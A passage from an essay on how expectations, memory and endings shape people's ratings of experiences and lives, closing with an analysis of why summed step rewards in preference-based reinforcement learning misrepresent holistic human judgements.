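A dentist tells a patient that her next filling will hurt, and she worries about it for a week. The filling hurts only a little, and she is relieved. As she leaves, the dentist tells her she will need a root canal next month. When a friend asks about the visit, she calls it awful.

Expectations affected this patient in three ways. She felt worried for a week (*anticipation*). Her relief came from the difference between what she expected and what she got (*surprise*). Her belief about next month changed her judgement of a visit that was already over (*forecast*).

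### Savouring and dread

Economists usually assume that people want good things soon and bad things late. Loewenstein (1987), in *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption*, pointed out that people also store expensive champagne for years and bring dental appointments forward. He attributed this to *savouring*, the pleasure of looking forward to something good, and *dread*, the displeasure of expecting something bad.

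For a brief event, his model of these feelings comes close to this formula:

feeling d days before the event = α × value of the event × e^(−δd)

Here α is how vividly the person can imagine the event, and δ is how quickly the feeling fades as the event gets further away. The person values a future event by adding up the feelings during the wait and the event itself, discounting each by how far in the future it is.

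Suppose α is 0.4 and the feeling halves with each extra day of distance. A pleasure worth 10 then gives savouring worth 2 the day before, 1 two days before and 0.5 three days before. If the person also discounts everything by 5% a day, the pleasure and its savouring are together worth 10 to her now if it happens today, 11.5 if it happens tomorrow, 11.9 if it happens in two days and 8.6 if it happens in ten. A short wait raises the total because savouring adds more than discounting removes, but discounting outweighs savouring when the wait is long.

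For a pain of the same size, her preferences reverse. She would rather have it today than on any of the next seven days, but she would rather put it off for eight days or more than have it today. Loewenstein describes the same pattern in real patients, who avoid the dentist as long as possible but ask for the first available appointment once a reminder card arrives.

To test the idea, Loewenstein asked 30 students for the most they would pay now to get or avoid various outcomes, immediately or after delays of up to ten years. On average, they would pay more for a kiss from a film star in three days than for one right away. They would also pay slightly more to avoid an electric shock in three days than an immediate one, and substantially more to avoid one in one or ten years. For gains and losses of money, they showed the usual pattern of valuing delayed outcomes less. He chose the kiss because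 his model predicts that people delay pleasures that are brief and easy to imagine, and because a kiss does not get scarcer with time or need three days of preparation.

The payments were hypothetical, and the answers about the distant shocks fit the model only if dread fades very slowly over the years. In another survey, he asked people for the lowest wage, paid immediately, that they would accept for cleaning 100 hamster cages. On average, they wanted $30 to do the job within a week and $37 to do it in a year. Only 2 of the 37 respondents wanted less for the later date. Dread would explain the extra $7, but so would reluctance to commit to a job so far ahead.

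Experiments with real pain are more convincing. Berns, Chappelow and colleagues (2006), in *Neurobiological Substrates of Dread*, scanned participants' brains as they waited for electric shocks. Some chose a stronger shock immediately over a weaker one later to avoid the wait. In *Dread and the Disvalue of Future Pain* (2013), 26 of 33 participants preferred to have the same painful shock sooner, and they too would accept more pain to hasten it. Their preference for an early shock grew with the length of the delay and then levelled off. A model in which dread rises exponentially as the pain gets closer fitted these choices best.

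The evidence for savouring is less consistent. In one of Loewenstein's surveys, 84% of 37 students wanted a fancy French dinner next weekend instead of this weekend. But in his later study with Prelec, most of those who preferred French food wanted the dinner in one month, not two. His model can fit both results if the best delay is about a week. Hardisty and Weber (2020), in *Impatience and Savoring vs. Dread*, argue that people's preferences about timing differ for good and bad events because anticipation works differently for each.

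### Surprise and momentary happiness

In the contrast effects described above, people compare one experience with another. They also compare an outcome with what they expected. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, measured how much this second comparison affects happiness. In their study, 26 people each made 150 choices between a guaranteed amount of money and a gamble. After every two or three choices, they moved a slider to show how happy they were at that moment, and the researchers converted its position to a scale from 0 to 100.

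Their model of these moment ratings is

happiness after trial t = w₀ + w₁ × Σ γ^(t−j) CRⱼ + w₂ × Σ γ^(t−j) EVⱼ + w₃ × Σ γ^(t−j) RPEⱼ

where each sum runs over all trials j from the first to the latest, and the terms are as follows:

- CR, the *certain reward*, is the amount the person gets by choosing the safe option. It is zero if she gambles.
- EV, the *expected value*, is the average payout of the gamble she chooses. An even chance of £2 or nothing has an expected value of £1.
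- RPE, the *reward prediction error*, is the gamble's actual payout minus its expected value. Both EV and RPE are zero if she takes the safe option.
- γ, the *forgetting factor*, is between 0 and 1. An event's effect shrinks by this factor with every later trial.
- w₀ is the person's baseline, which *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* (2024) uses as a measure of general mood. The other weights are the effects of one pound of each kind.

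Suppose a woman plays three trials. Her baseline is 50, her weights are 5 for certain rewards, 4 for expected value and 8 for prediction errors, and her forgetting factor is 0.6. The forgetting factor is close to the average in the study, and the other numbers are invented.

| Trial | What happens | CR | EV | RPE | Happiness afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gambles on £2 or nothing, wins £2 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 62.0 |
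| 2 | Takes a certain £1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 62.2 |
| 3 | Gambles on winning £3 or losing £1, loses £1 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 45.3 |

The first gamble adds 4 × 1 for the expected value and 8 × 1 for the good surprise, which raises her happiness from 50 to 62. By the second trial, those 12 points have shrunk to 0.6 × 12 = 7.2, and the certain pound adds 5. By the third, the 12.2 points above her baseline have shrunk to 7.3. The new gamble adds 4 for its expected value and subtracts 16 for the bad surprise, so she ends at 50 + 7.3 + 4 − 16 = 45.3, which is lower than where she started even though she has made £2.

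The participants made money on average, but their happiness did not rise. Their average rating was 60 at the start and 54 at the end, a difference that could be due to chance. On average, the model accounted for 47% of the variance in a participant's ratings. All three kinds of event raised happiness, and prediction errors had larger weights than expected values. With the average forgetting factor of 0.61, a pound received five trials ago had 8% of the effect of a pound just received.

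Some of that 47% comes from fitting five numbers to each person separately. When Rutledge and colleagues used the weights from this experiment to predict the ratings in three others, the weights still explained a median of more than 23% of the variance in each. One of the three was a smartphone game with 18,420 players, in which the pattern of weights was the same. In another, the researchers constantly showed participants their total earnings, and the results hardly changed, so people were not just reporting how much money they thought they had. *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (Vanhasbroeck et al., 2021), a preregistered replication, mostly confirmed the results, according to FORRT's atlas of replications.

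Surprise may also make people notice duration. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that length could affect the overall rating of an episode that is much longer or shorter than expected. For example, a patient who expects ten minutes in the chair but spends forty there may remember how long it took.

### One bonus with different totals

Because feelings depend on expectations, so does the value of an outcome. For the woman in the example, £2 adds 10 points if it is certain and 12 if she wins it in a gamble on £2 or nothing. If the gamble is on £2 or £4, she expects £3 and gets £1 less, so the £2 adds only 4 × 3 − 8 × 1 = 4 points.

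Low expectations make people happier with a given result, but they make the wait for it less pleasant. A pound of expected value adds 4 points in this example but also takes 8 off the surprise. In one experiment, Rutledge and colleagues hid the results of about half the gambles, and people were happier after choosing a gamble with a higher expected value even when they didn't learn whether they had won.

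Anticipation therefore belongs in total utility. *Temporal Profiles of Instant Utility During Anticipation, Event, and Recall* (Baucells and Bellezza, 2016) calculates the total by adding up a person's feelings before, during and after an event. Suppose an employee may get a bonus on Thursday, and she rates each day from Monday to Thursday on a scale where zero is neutral. The ratings below are invented.

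| What happens | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bonus comes as a surprise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| The company announces the bonus on Monday and pays it | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| The company announces the bonus on Monday and cancels it | 1 | 2 | 3 | −5 | 1 |
| There is no bonus and no announcement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bonus totals 8 points as a surprise and 11 when the company announces it in advance. An analyst can't simply add the 6 points of savouring to a fixed value of 8, because the announcement also makes Thursday less exciting. The ranking also depends on when the ratings begin. If the analyst collects them only on Thursday, the surprise looks better, by 8 to 5.

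Where the record ends also matters. In the happiness model, an event keeps affecting later ratings. With a forgetting factor of 0.6, its effects eventually add up to 2.5 times the initial one. If the record stops right after the event, the sum includes only the initial effect.

The third row is the most awkward for anyone who wants to maximise the sum. The employee gets nothing, but her total is higher than if the company had never mentioned a bonus. An adviser who cared only about this total would recommend false promises whenever the savouring outweighed the disappointment. Such promises would not work for long, since people can savour only what they believe will happen. Loewenstein makes this point about people who keep postponing their own pleasures. Someone who puts off opening a bottle of wine too many times stops believing that she will ever drink it, and can no longer look forward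 to it.

He also found that a later event can change the value of an earlier one. The 37 students, most of whom had postponed the French dinner, chose again with a lobster dinner fixed for the weekend after next in both options. Now 57% wanted the French dinner this weekend. The lobster dinner should have made no difference if people valued each weekend independently. Loewenstein's explanation is that it already gave them something to savour next weekend, which left this weekend as the dull one. The students may also have wanted to avoid two rich dinners on consecutive weekends. Either reason contradicts the assumption that people value each part of a sequence independently of the others.

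### Hope that disappears from the rating

The employee whose bonus was cancelled had three pleasant days, and her total is slightly positive, but she probably won't describe the week that way. Kahneman and colleagues, citing a 1993 study by Ziv Carmon and Kahneman, say that people may leave out the pleasure of hoping for a good outcome when they rate an episode that ends in disappointment.

If the hope no longer counts, only the end matters, and she rates the week −5. Neither the sum nor the peak-end rule predicts that rating. Her best moment was a 3 and her last a −5, so the peak-end average is −1. Kahneman and colleagues say only that people may discount the peak in such a situation.

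This could happen because she forgets how hopeful she was, or because she remembers but decides that the hope shouldn't count, since it rested on a false belief. Many people would agree with that decision, although the pleasure she felt on Wednesday was as real as any other.

Beliefs can also take the place of memories. Read and Loewenstein (1999), in *Enduring Pain for Money*, describe a study in which women who had never given birth rated the intensity of labour pain the same as women who had. In another study, women's daily reports showed little or no increase in distress during menstruation, but they later remembered more distress than they had reported. Their memories were closer to their theories about menstruation than to their daily reports.

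Read and Loewenstein found something similar with ice water. People who had only read a description of the procedure estimated about the same intensity of pain as people who had put a hand in the water. But those who had only read about it were willing to accept more of the pain for money. The people who had felt the pain had learned something that affected their decisions but not their ratings.

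### Judging the past by what comes next

The patient who called her mild filling awful was thinking about the root canal. A chess player may rate a move that loses her queen as excellent because she expects it to win her the game. Both ratings depend on more than the feelings or events of the period being rated, which is why some preference models in machine learning include the expected future.

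Surprising outcomes often change what people expect next, so it is hard to separate the effect of the surprise from that of the new expectation. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) used a task in which participants had to learn how likely each option was to pay out, while the size of the reward varied independently. Happiness depended on how surprising it was that an option paid out, which helped participants learn their chances, but not on the size of the reward, which taught them nothing about those chances. This substantially revises the 2014 model, which measured surprise in pounds. A win may make people happy partly because it is good news about later trials, but they may also be reacting to winning itself.

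Hoping for something better can also lower people's satisfaction with a choice they have already made. Mogilner, Shiv and Iyengar (2013), in *Eternal Quest for the Best*, compared people who saw their options one at a time with people who saw them all at once. The first group tended to imagine that a better option would turn up, and they were less satisfied with what they chose. They were comparing it with an imagined option, so a researcher would not find their standard of comparison even in a full record of the options they were offered.

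## Whether an overall rating that differs from the sum is a mistake

When psychologists call it a bias to rate a dental visit with pain levels of 2-5-8-4 as milder than one with 2-5-8, they assume that there is a correct answer. Kahneman and colleagues argued in 1997 that the correct answer comes from adding up the moments, a rule they derived from a few premises about what makes one experience better than another. Anyone who thinks an overall rating can differ from the sum without being wrong has to reject at least one of these premises, and some are more plausible than others.

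### How the premises lead to a sum

The derivation starts from three premises:

- *Neutral stretches*: adding a period of neutral feeling to an experience does not change its total utility.
- *Better moments*: making a moment feel better never lowers the total.
- *Better parts*: replacing one part of an experience with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole.

The assumptions about neutral stretches and better moments are enough to rule out the patient's preference. Adding five minutes without discomfort to the short visit gives 2-5-8-0 and leaves the total the same. Raising the discomfort in those five minutes from 0 to 4 can't improve the visit, so 2-5-8-4 is no better than 2-5-8. The principle that adding discomfort can't improve an experience is called temporal monotonicity. Most students in the cold-water experiment violated it when they chose to repeat the longer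 trial.

The sum itself also requires the premise about better parts. If two visits share a part, that part can't affect which visit is better. The difference between an 8 and a 5 in the first five minutes therefore has the same importance whatever happens afterwards. The economist W. M. Gorman proved in 1968 that when this holds for every period, and there are at least three periods, each one makes its own contribution and the better experience is the one with the higher sum of contributions. (The proof also assumes that tiny changes in feeling don't cause jumps in the total.)

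So far, an 8 in the last five minutes could still contribute more than an 8 in the first five. The premise about neutral stretches rules this out. The visits 8-0-0 and 0-0-8 both consist of five minutes at 8 plus neutral time, so both have the same total as the five minutes alone. An 8 therefore contributes the same amount wherever it falls, so the order of the moments doesn't matter, and 2-5-8 is exactly as bad as 8-5-2. Dividing the visit into ever shorter periods turns the sum into an integral.

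The premises do not determine how much an 8 contributes compared with a 2. Suppose each moment contributes the square of its discomfort rating. The visit 2-5-8 then totals 4 + 25 + 64 = 93, and the 8 supplies 69% of the total, compared with 53% when the ratings are added. With a steeper transformation, the total would depend almost entirely on the worst moments. The three premises therefore permit extra weight on the peak but not on the end, and no transformation they allow makes 2-5-8-4 better than 2-5-8.

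An analyst can find the right transformation by working out which combinations of intensity and duration are equivalent. *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility* (Mitrouchev, 2023) gives the example of a planner who judges that one minute of pain at −5 is as bad as two minutes at −3. For this planner, a −5 has to count twice as much as a −3.

A further premise, that a point of relief is worth the same anywhere on the scale, rules out the transformation. It means that if two experiences improve by the same number of points for the same length of time, the better one must stay better. Squared ratings break this premise. They total 34 for the visit 5-3 and 36 for the visit 6-0, so 5-3 is milder. Taking one point off the 3 and one point off the 6 changes the totals to 29 for 5-2 and 25 for 5-0, which reverses the order. Only contributions proportional to the ratings avoid such reversals,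 which leaves the plain sum.

Several rules describe people's actual ratings better than the sum does, but they all conflict with the original three premises. The table shows where they conflict, using the trend formula with c = 1.

| Rule | Neutral stretches change nothing | Better moments never hurt | Better parts improve the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mean | No | Yes | Only if the parts are equally long |
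| Peak-end average | No | Yes | No |
| Trend formula | No | No | No |

Adding five comfortable minutes to the end of 2-5-8 would lower the mean from 5 to 3.75 and the peak-end average from 8 to 4 without removing any of the pain.

### What the moment ratings have to contain

The premise about neutral stretches needs a fixed zero point, and Mitrouchev doubts that the zero point stays fixed. A woman who becomes rich enough to eat caviar may no longer enjoy tuna, and her new circumstances could also change what she calls neutral. Kahneman and colleagues answer a similar worry by comparing feelings to temperature. If someone puts each hand in a different pail of warm water, both hands eventually feel neither hot nor cold, even though one pail is warmer. Different temperatures can thus produce the same neutral feeling. They concede that the scale probably shifts between radically different situations,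 such as a person's experiences as a baby and as an adult. Their answer is therefore more convincing for a short experience, such as a visit to the dentist, than for a whole life.

The premise about better parts is reasonable only if the moment ratings already include every effect of earlier and expected events. It seems plainly false if the parts are activities. Kahneman and colleagues point out that whether someone would enjoy a strenuous walk in the afternoon more than a book depends on whether she spent the morning playing tennis or sitting at a computer. They apply the premise to feelings instead. If the tennis has tired her out, she will rate the walk lower while she is on it, and the sum will reflect that.

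Mitrouchev is not satisfied with this reply. He imagines John, who plays football and then has a beer, and rates the football 6 and the beer 7. If John has the beer first, he rates it 5 and the football −3, because he is running on a full stomach. The totals are 13 and 2, so Mitrouchev asks how the order could not matter.

The order of the events clearly matters, but the sum gives the right result here because the two afternoons contain different feelings. The premises imply only that an afternoon of 7 followed by 6 is as good as one of 6 followed by 7. Mitrouchev's proposed "time distance" condition is still useful. Under it, an analyst could rearrange two episodes only if they are too far apart to affect each other. Without this condition, someone who knew John's ratings of 6 and 7 might predict a total of 13 for the reverse order too.

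Kahneman defended the premise again in 2000 with a thought experiment that Mitrouchev discusses. A man unexpectedly wins $500 and then $10,000, and suddenly dies. He would have enjoyed the smaller prize less if it had come second, so the order of the prizes matters. But if we know only how strong his last two pleasures were, Kahneman sees no compelling reason to care which came first. Someone who believes that a life should end on a high note will disagree, so the thought experiment mainly shows what people have to accept if they adopt the premise.

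The derivation also assumes that an hour of a given feeling counts the same whenever it happens. Mitrouchev objects that people may have personal reasons to weight some times more than others. A man might care little about feeling −2 when he gets up for work and a great deal about feeling 7 when he plays with his cat in the evening. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that such weights need a reason. He imagined a man who doesn't care about any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday, and so would choose a painful operation on a Tuesday over a much less painful one on the Wednesday. The day of the week is no reason to prefer more pain. Coming last looks like no better a reason to give a feeling extra weight, unless something about endings makes them important.

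### Effects that outlast the record

Kahneman and colleagues apply their analysis only where "a separate value judgment" makes people's feelings a relevant standard, which is a narrower claim than their critics sometimes suggest. They say the set of such cases is "certainly not empty". Read (2024), in *Back to Kahneman*, tries to work out what that judgement would involve and ends up less confident than they are.

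An overall rating that differs from the sum of the moment-by-moment ratings is a mistake only if those ratings capture everything a person feels. Patients in the colonoscopy studies reported their pain, but they may also have felt fear, hope or curiosity. A guest at a party may tell a researcher how happy the party is making her and leave out her worry about a medical test.

The experience would also have to leave the rest of the person's life unchanged, so that it would add the same amount to any life. Read cannot think of such an experience. Recalling a painful colonoscopy he had as a PhD student still makes him double up in fear. An analyst can include such effects by extending the record, but some will fall outside it unless it covers the person's whole life. Read concludes that there may be very few cases, or none, in which we can confidently say that someone chose the worse experience.

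Counting after-effects can change which of the two dental visits has less total discomfort. Suppose the patient later spends ten five-minute periods thinking about her visit. If she had the short visit (2-5-8), each of those periods has a discomfort of 1. If she had the long visit (2-5-8-4), she remembers it as milder, and each period has a discomfort of 0.5. The short visit then totals 15 + 10 = 25 and the long one 19 + 5 = 24, so her preference for the long visit would be correct under the same summing rule.

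Whether a less unpleasant memory can make up for extra discomfort depends on the experience. It is hard to believe that the memory of a minute in cold water troubled the students for long enough to justify another thirty seconds of it. The idea is more plausible for a colonoscopy, because the extra discomfort lasts only a minute or so and some patients remember the procedure with fear for years.

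Read adds a case in which even a complete record of a person's moments might not settle whether their overall rating is a mistake. Vincent van Gogh, at least in legend, struggled all his life to master his art and got no reward for it. Many unremarkable people may have had better moments than he did, but he might still have preferred his own life to a happy, unremarkable one.

### Lives with the same sum

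In *Well-Being and Time*, David Velleman (1991) asks readers to compare two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and years of setbacks, and ends with success and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, and ends in disaster and a miserable old age. Each moment in one life is matched by an equally good moment in the other, so the sums are the same. Velleman expects most people to say that the life that improves is better. Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, finds this view plausible and asks what could explain it.

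If the view is right, the premise about better parts is false for lives, and the premise about better moments may be false too. Someone who values improvement enough would have to say that a happier childhood could make a life worse by turning its improvement into a decline.

People who believe in adding up well-being reply that readers add assumptions of their own and may imagine, for example, that joys and miseries are more intense in maturity than in childhood. Daily Philosophy's *Happy Endings* describes another possible mistake. A reader may look at the two lives from her own age and compare only their second halves, in which the improving life does contain more happiness.

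Velleman doubts that hidden assumptions explain the preference for lives that improve. He thinks people asked for their reasons would say that it is better for a life to improve, other things being equal, not that the best retirement is better than the best childhood. He also argues that if the value of a life were a sum, fifteen happy years would permanently limit how badly the life could turn out, yet nobody thinks this way after reading the opening chapters of a biography. This argument has less force than the original comparison, because with fifty or sixty years to go, the limits would be so wide that a reader would hardly notice them.

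Velleman thinks events late in a life affect its value because they change the meaning of what happened before, not because later years count for more. He imagines offering a politician ten years of success, either in his thirties or in his fifties, without telling him anything else about his life. Velleman suspects the man would be indifferent until he learned that the later success would follow a long climb and the earlier one would come just before a fall. An election victory shows that the politician's years of effort were worthwhile. Winning the lottery and retiring might make him just as well off, but it would make those years look unnecessary.

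In another of Velleman's examples, a person has ten unhappy years of marriage. In one version, she divorces and is happy with someone else. In the other, the marriage matures into a happy one. She is equally well off at each moment in both versions, but the bad years become the foundation of her happiness only in the second. Velleman thinks this can make the second life better.

The two versions have identical profiles, so the sum, the peak-end average and the trend formula are the same for both. Velleman's view therefore offers little support to people who follow the peak-end rule. He gives endings special importance when they are connected to what came before, and in most of the experiments on pain they are not. Slightly warmer water does not redeem the minute of cold water before it in the way a happy marriage can redeem the unhappy years that led to it.

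*A new well-being atomism* tries to accept that such connections matter while keeping the idea that a life is only as good as its moments. It proposes a broader account of how good a moment is for a person, which could include its relations to other moments. This resembles Kahneman and colleagues' reply about tennis and walking, but it makes total utility harder to measure. If later events can change a moment's value, a rating collected during that moment can't include everything that matters.

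### The James Dean effect

We can compare these philosophical views with how people judge invented lives. People rate a wonderful life lower when mildly pleasant years are added, and a terrible life higher when moderately bad years are added. *End Effects of Rated Life Quality* calls the first result the "James Dean effect", after the film star who died young, and the second the "Alexander Solzhenitsyn effect", after the Russian writer who survived Soviet labour camps.

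Suppose a life has thirty years at 9 and then ten more at 4, on a scale where zero is neutral. The extra years raise the sum from 270 to 310 but lower the mean from 9 to 7.75 and the peak-end average from 9 to 6.5. If the ten years at 4 come in the middle instead, the mean is still 7.75 but the peak-end average stays at 9. The three studies found that extra years had a weaker effect in the middle of a life than at its end. Simple averaging can't explain that difference, so raters must have given the ending some extra weight.

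Someone who agrees with Velleman could say that the participants were expressing a value, since years of mild contentment might turn a story of brilliance into one of anticlimax. But the James Dean effect conflicts with both the premise about better parts and temporal monotonicity, which follows from the other two premises. It also implies that the added pleasant years are worse than death. Probably few people would turn down ten pleasant years to protect the shape of their life. Participants also neglected how long the lives lasted, which a concern for shape doesn't justify.

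A related experiment makes it easier to tell a value from an error. In *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives* (Rozin and Stellar, 2009), 68 students read 18 short life stories. In one, Alex discovers a drug at 35 and the world praises him until he dies at 75. In another, José goes to prison at 35 for his political activities and dies there at 75. In other versions, people learn after Alex's death that the drug causes birth defects, or José becomes a national hero after he dies. The students rated how good each life was and how much total happiness and unhappiness it contained, all from 0 to 100.

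| Life story | Goodness | Total happiness | Total unhappiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex, up to his death | 86.0 | 84.8 | 18.4 |
| Alex, with his drug discredited later | 57.9 | 71.7 | 31.6 |
| José, up to his death | 24.6 | 30.0 | 71.1 |
| José, honoured later | 46.1 | 38.8 | 64.8 |

The changes in goodness are easy to defend. Many people care about what they leave behind, and Alex devoted his life to curing diseases, so it may be worse for him that his drug did more harm than good. A separate group of 38 students rated how engaging the stories were, and these ratings had almost no correlation (0.06) with the goodness ratings, so the first group wasn't just rewarding an exciting plot. For example, an ordinary family man's life was rated the least engaging but came second for goodness.

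The changes in the happiness ratings are harder to defend, because nothing that happens after Alex's death can reduce the happiness he felt. Rozin and Stellar suggest that a story's new ending may affect every judgement about it, or that the students found it hard to set aside something they knew and Alex didn't. Some students may also have taken "total happiness" to mean something other than happiness added up over a lifetime. If students did understand it as that sum, their answers were wrong, regardless of what makes a life good.

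The colonoscopy patients had to rate their total pain, so a patient who ignored duration answered that question poorly. The same answer could be a fair reply to a friend who only asked how the procedure was.

There is no such check for questions about how good or desirable a life is. One test is to show people both lives together and see whether they still prefer the one that ends early. The preference for a longer painful trial almost disappears under this test, which suggests that people do not endorse it. Velleman's preference for the improving life is different, because his readers see both lives and know that the sums are equal. Rozin and Stellar's students rated both versions of each story but could not look back at their earlier ratings, so their answers are not a test of this kind.

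A side-by-side comparison is not completely neutral, however, because it lets people ignore the years that the two lives share. Ignoring them is legitimate if the premise about better parts is true, but Velleman would say that the extra years can change the meaning of the shared ones. So a preference that survives the comparison is good evidence of a value, but a preference may disappear only because the comparison kept people from considering each life as a whole. People's reasons would help to decide between these explanations. Someone who says "The last years made the earlier ones pointless" is giving the kind of reason Velleman describes, but a student who realises that he hadn't thought about the length has found a mistake.

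### Living with the memory

In a 2010 talk, Kahneman described a man who was listening to a recording of a symphony when there was a screech near the end. The man said it had ruined the whole experience, but Kahneman argued that it had ruined only his memory of it. His "experiencing self" had already enjoyed nearly all of the music, though his "remembering self" had nothing good left. The two selves are a way of talking about moment ratings and overall ratings, but they also raise the question of which self's interests should count.

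Read points out that this division can obscure how memory contributes to well-being. Judging how good the symphony was only measures the experience, but recalling it is a new experience, which can itself be pleasant or unpleasant. If the man is annoyed about the screech for years, his annoyance belongs in the sum along with his enjoyment of the music.

Another argument is that memories have value beyond the feelings they cause. In a 2005 article, Kahneman and the economist Robert Sugden suggested that a person can see her life as a growing stock of good and bad memories. Since she remembers only selected moments, the plan that gives her the most happiness over time may not give her the best stock of memories.

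By 2018, Kahneman had moved further in this direction. In an interview with the newspaper *Haaretz*, which Mitrouchev quotes, he said that "people don't want to be happy the way I've defined the term". He had come to believe that they want to be satisfied with their lives, which they judge by what they remember and the story they tell about themselves. This claim about what people want weakens the case for using the sum to decide what is good for them, but it does not show that the sum was the wrong measure of how they felt.

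In response to this change of view, Mitrouchev suggests building the theory on remembered feelings instead. Under that theory, if a patient has had both a short and an extended colonoscopy and remembers the extended one as milder, her doctor should repeat the extended one, even though it involved more pain. Mitrouchev also considers going back to people's choices as the measure of their welfare, since choices tend to follow memories. He cites a 2017 study by Akay and colleagues, who found that most British households made choices consistent with maximising their reported well-being. But a report of well-being is usually an overall judgement itself, so its agreement with people's choices can't show that those choices gave them the best experience from moment to moment.

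If only memory counted, a surgeon could replace the anaesthetic with a drug that erased all memory of the operation, and the patient would lose nothing. A doctor who considered only feelings during a procedure would have to refuse one extra minute of mild discomfort that could spare a patient years of dread. Redelmeier and Kahneman wrote in 1996 that when some pain is unavoidable, doctors may have to decide whether patients' experiences or their memories matter more. Anyone who trains a system on overall ratings faces a similar decision. Adding up feelings over a longer period, including the times when the patient remembers the procedure, avoids both unwelcome results, but it requires ratings that nobody collected in the colonoscopy studies.

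## Why a reward summed over steps misreads human ratings

A researcher who trains a robot on people's judgements has to turn each judgement of a whole clip into rewards for single steps. The argument that the usual method gets this wrong has three premises and a conclusion:

- People judge a segment as a whole.
- The standard preference model treats that judgement as a sum of independent step rewards.
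- People's judgements of a whole are not sums of their judgements of its parts.
- Training adjusts the step rewards until their sums fit the judgements as closely as possible, so the rewards absorb any difference between a person's own rule and addition.

The experiments showing that people do not add mostly concern feelings, and people who compare clips of a robot may use another rule.

Researchers rely on the summing assumption mainly in robotics, games and other control tasks. Bewley and Lecue reason that nobody can know in advance which steps made a run good, so they give every step an equal share of the credit.

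The assumption that people rate an experience by summing its steps doesn't matter when a language model gets one score for a whole reply, because the sum has only one term. The score may reflect a reader's liking for a strong last paragraph, but nobody divides it among the sentences. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, point out that the developers of ChatGPT, Sparrow and Llama 2 also treated each turn of a conversation as a separate task, although rewards in a task with many steps normally accumulate. A developer who added up the scores of twenty replies would be assuming that people judge a conversation by the sum of its turns.

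### A reward for discomfort

Suppose a program plans dental visits and learns from a patient's comparisons between them. Each five-minute step feels bad (−8, such as drilling), mild (−4, such as polishing) or neutral (0, such as resting). The patient follows the peak-end rule exactly. The log-odds of her preferring visit A to visit B equal her evaluation of A minus her evaluation of B. (The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that she prefers A to the probability that she prefers B.) This is the standard formula with her evaluations in place of summed rewards.

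The patient rates bad-bad at −8 and bad-bad-mild at (−8 − 4) ÷ 2 = −6. The difference is 2, so she prefers the longer visit 88% of the time. When rewards are summed, the two bad steps cancel out because both visits include them, and only the reward for the mild step, polishing, remains. To reproduce the 88%, the program has to learn a reward of +2 for polishing, even though the patient dislikes it.

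| Visit | Sum of her feelings | Her evaluation | Learned reward from the mild steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bad steps | −16 | −8 | 0 |
| Two bad steps, then 1 mild | −20 | −6 | 2 |
| Two bad steps, then 10 mild | −56 | −6 | 20 |
| Two bad steps, then 100 mild | −416 | −6 | 200 |

If the program can only continue polishing or end the visit, and it doesn't discount later rewards, it will never end the visit. The last row already contains more than eight hours of polishing. The patient's evaluation improves with the first mild step and then stays at −6.

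This result also holds without the peak-end rule. A patient who takes the plain average rates the two shorter visits −8 and −6.67, which gives the mild step a reward of +1.33. Anyone whose rating improves when a mild step follows worse ones will teach the program to add mild steps.

A neutral ending also produces a contradiction. The patient rates bad-bad-neutral at −4, so a neutral step gets a reward of +4, which is 2 more than a mild step gets. But if she compares a single mild step with a single neutral one, she rates them −4 and 0, so the neutral reward has to be 4 higher than the mild one. No pair of step rewards fits all three comparisons.

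Training on equal and very large numbers of the three comparisons would produce a compromise, with rewards of about +1.9 for a mild step and +5.3 for a neutral one. These rewards predict that the patient will make the preferred choice 87%, 99.5% and 97% of the time, close to the true figures of 88%, 98% and 98%. A researcher who checked only how well the model predicts the patient's choices would be satisfied with it, even though it gives discomfort a positive reward when the reward should be negative.

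Showing the patient the program's own plans would help only partly. She is indifferent between ending with one mild step and ending with eleven. If researchers collect equal numbers of these comparisons and comparisons of bad-bad with bad-bad-mild, and fit the reward to only those two kinds, the reward for a mild step falls from 2 to about 0.015. That is still positive, so a program that doesn't discount future rewards gains from every extra mild step.

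The formula ignores order, so it predicts that the patient is equally likely to choose bad-mild or mild-bad. But she evaluates bad-mild at −6 and mild-bad at −8, and she chooses bad-mild 88% of the time.

### When a sum can represent preferences

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, hypothesised that every goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Michael Bowling and colleagues worked out what preferences must be like for this *reward hypothesis* to be true.

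Four of their conditions come from expected utility theory. A person must be able to compare any two prospects, and if she prefers A to B and B to C, she must prefer A to C. Mixing two prospects with the same third one must not reverse their order, and small changes in probability must not cause jumps in preference. Someone who meets these conditions acts as if she gave every possible course of events a number and chose the prospect with the highest average. The number can depend on the course of events in any way.

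A fifth condition makes the number a sum. For any step and any two possible continuations, A and B, the person must be indifferent between two coin-toss gambles. In the first, heads brings the step followed by A, and tails brings B alone. In the second, heads brings the step followed by B, and tails brings A alone. In both gambles, the step, A and B each have a one-half chance of occurring, so someone who adds up the values of the parts has no reason to prefer either gamble. Like the 1997 premise about better parts, the condition prevents the value of a part from depending on what accompanies it.

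The dental patient violates this condition. If the step is bad, A is mild and B is bad, the first gamble gives her bad-mild (−6) or bad alone (−8), an average of −7. The second gives her bad-bad (−8) or mild alone (−4), an average of −6, so she prefers it. Bowling and colleagues allow for discounting by changing the odds of the coin, but the peak-end rule still violates the condition. Odds of two to one would make her indifferent here, but not if A were neutral-neutral and B were mild-neutral.

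She can still meet the other four conditions, since she gives every visit a number and can choose by the average. Her preferences are therefore consistent, and an agent could maximise her evaluations directly, but not by adding up a fixed reward for each kind of step.

### Clips of equal length

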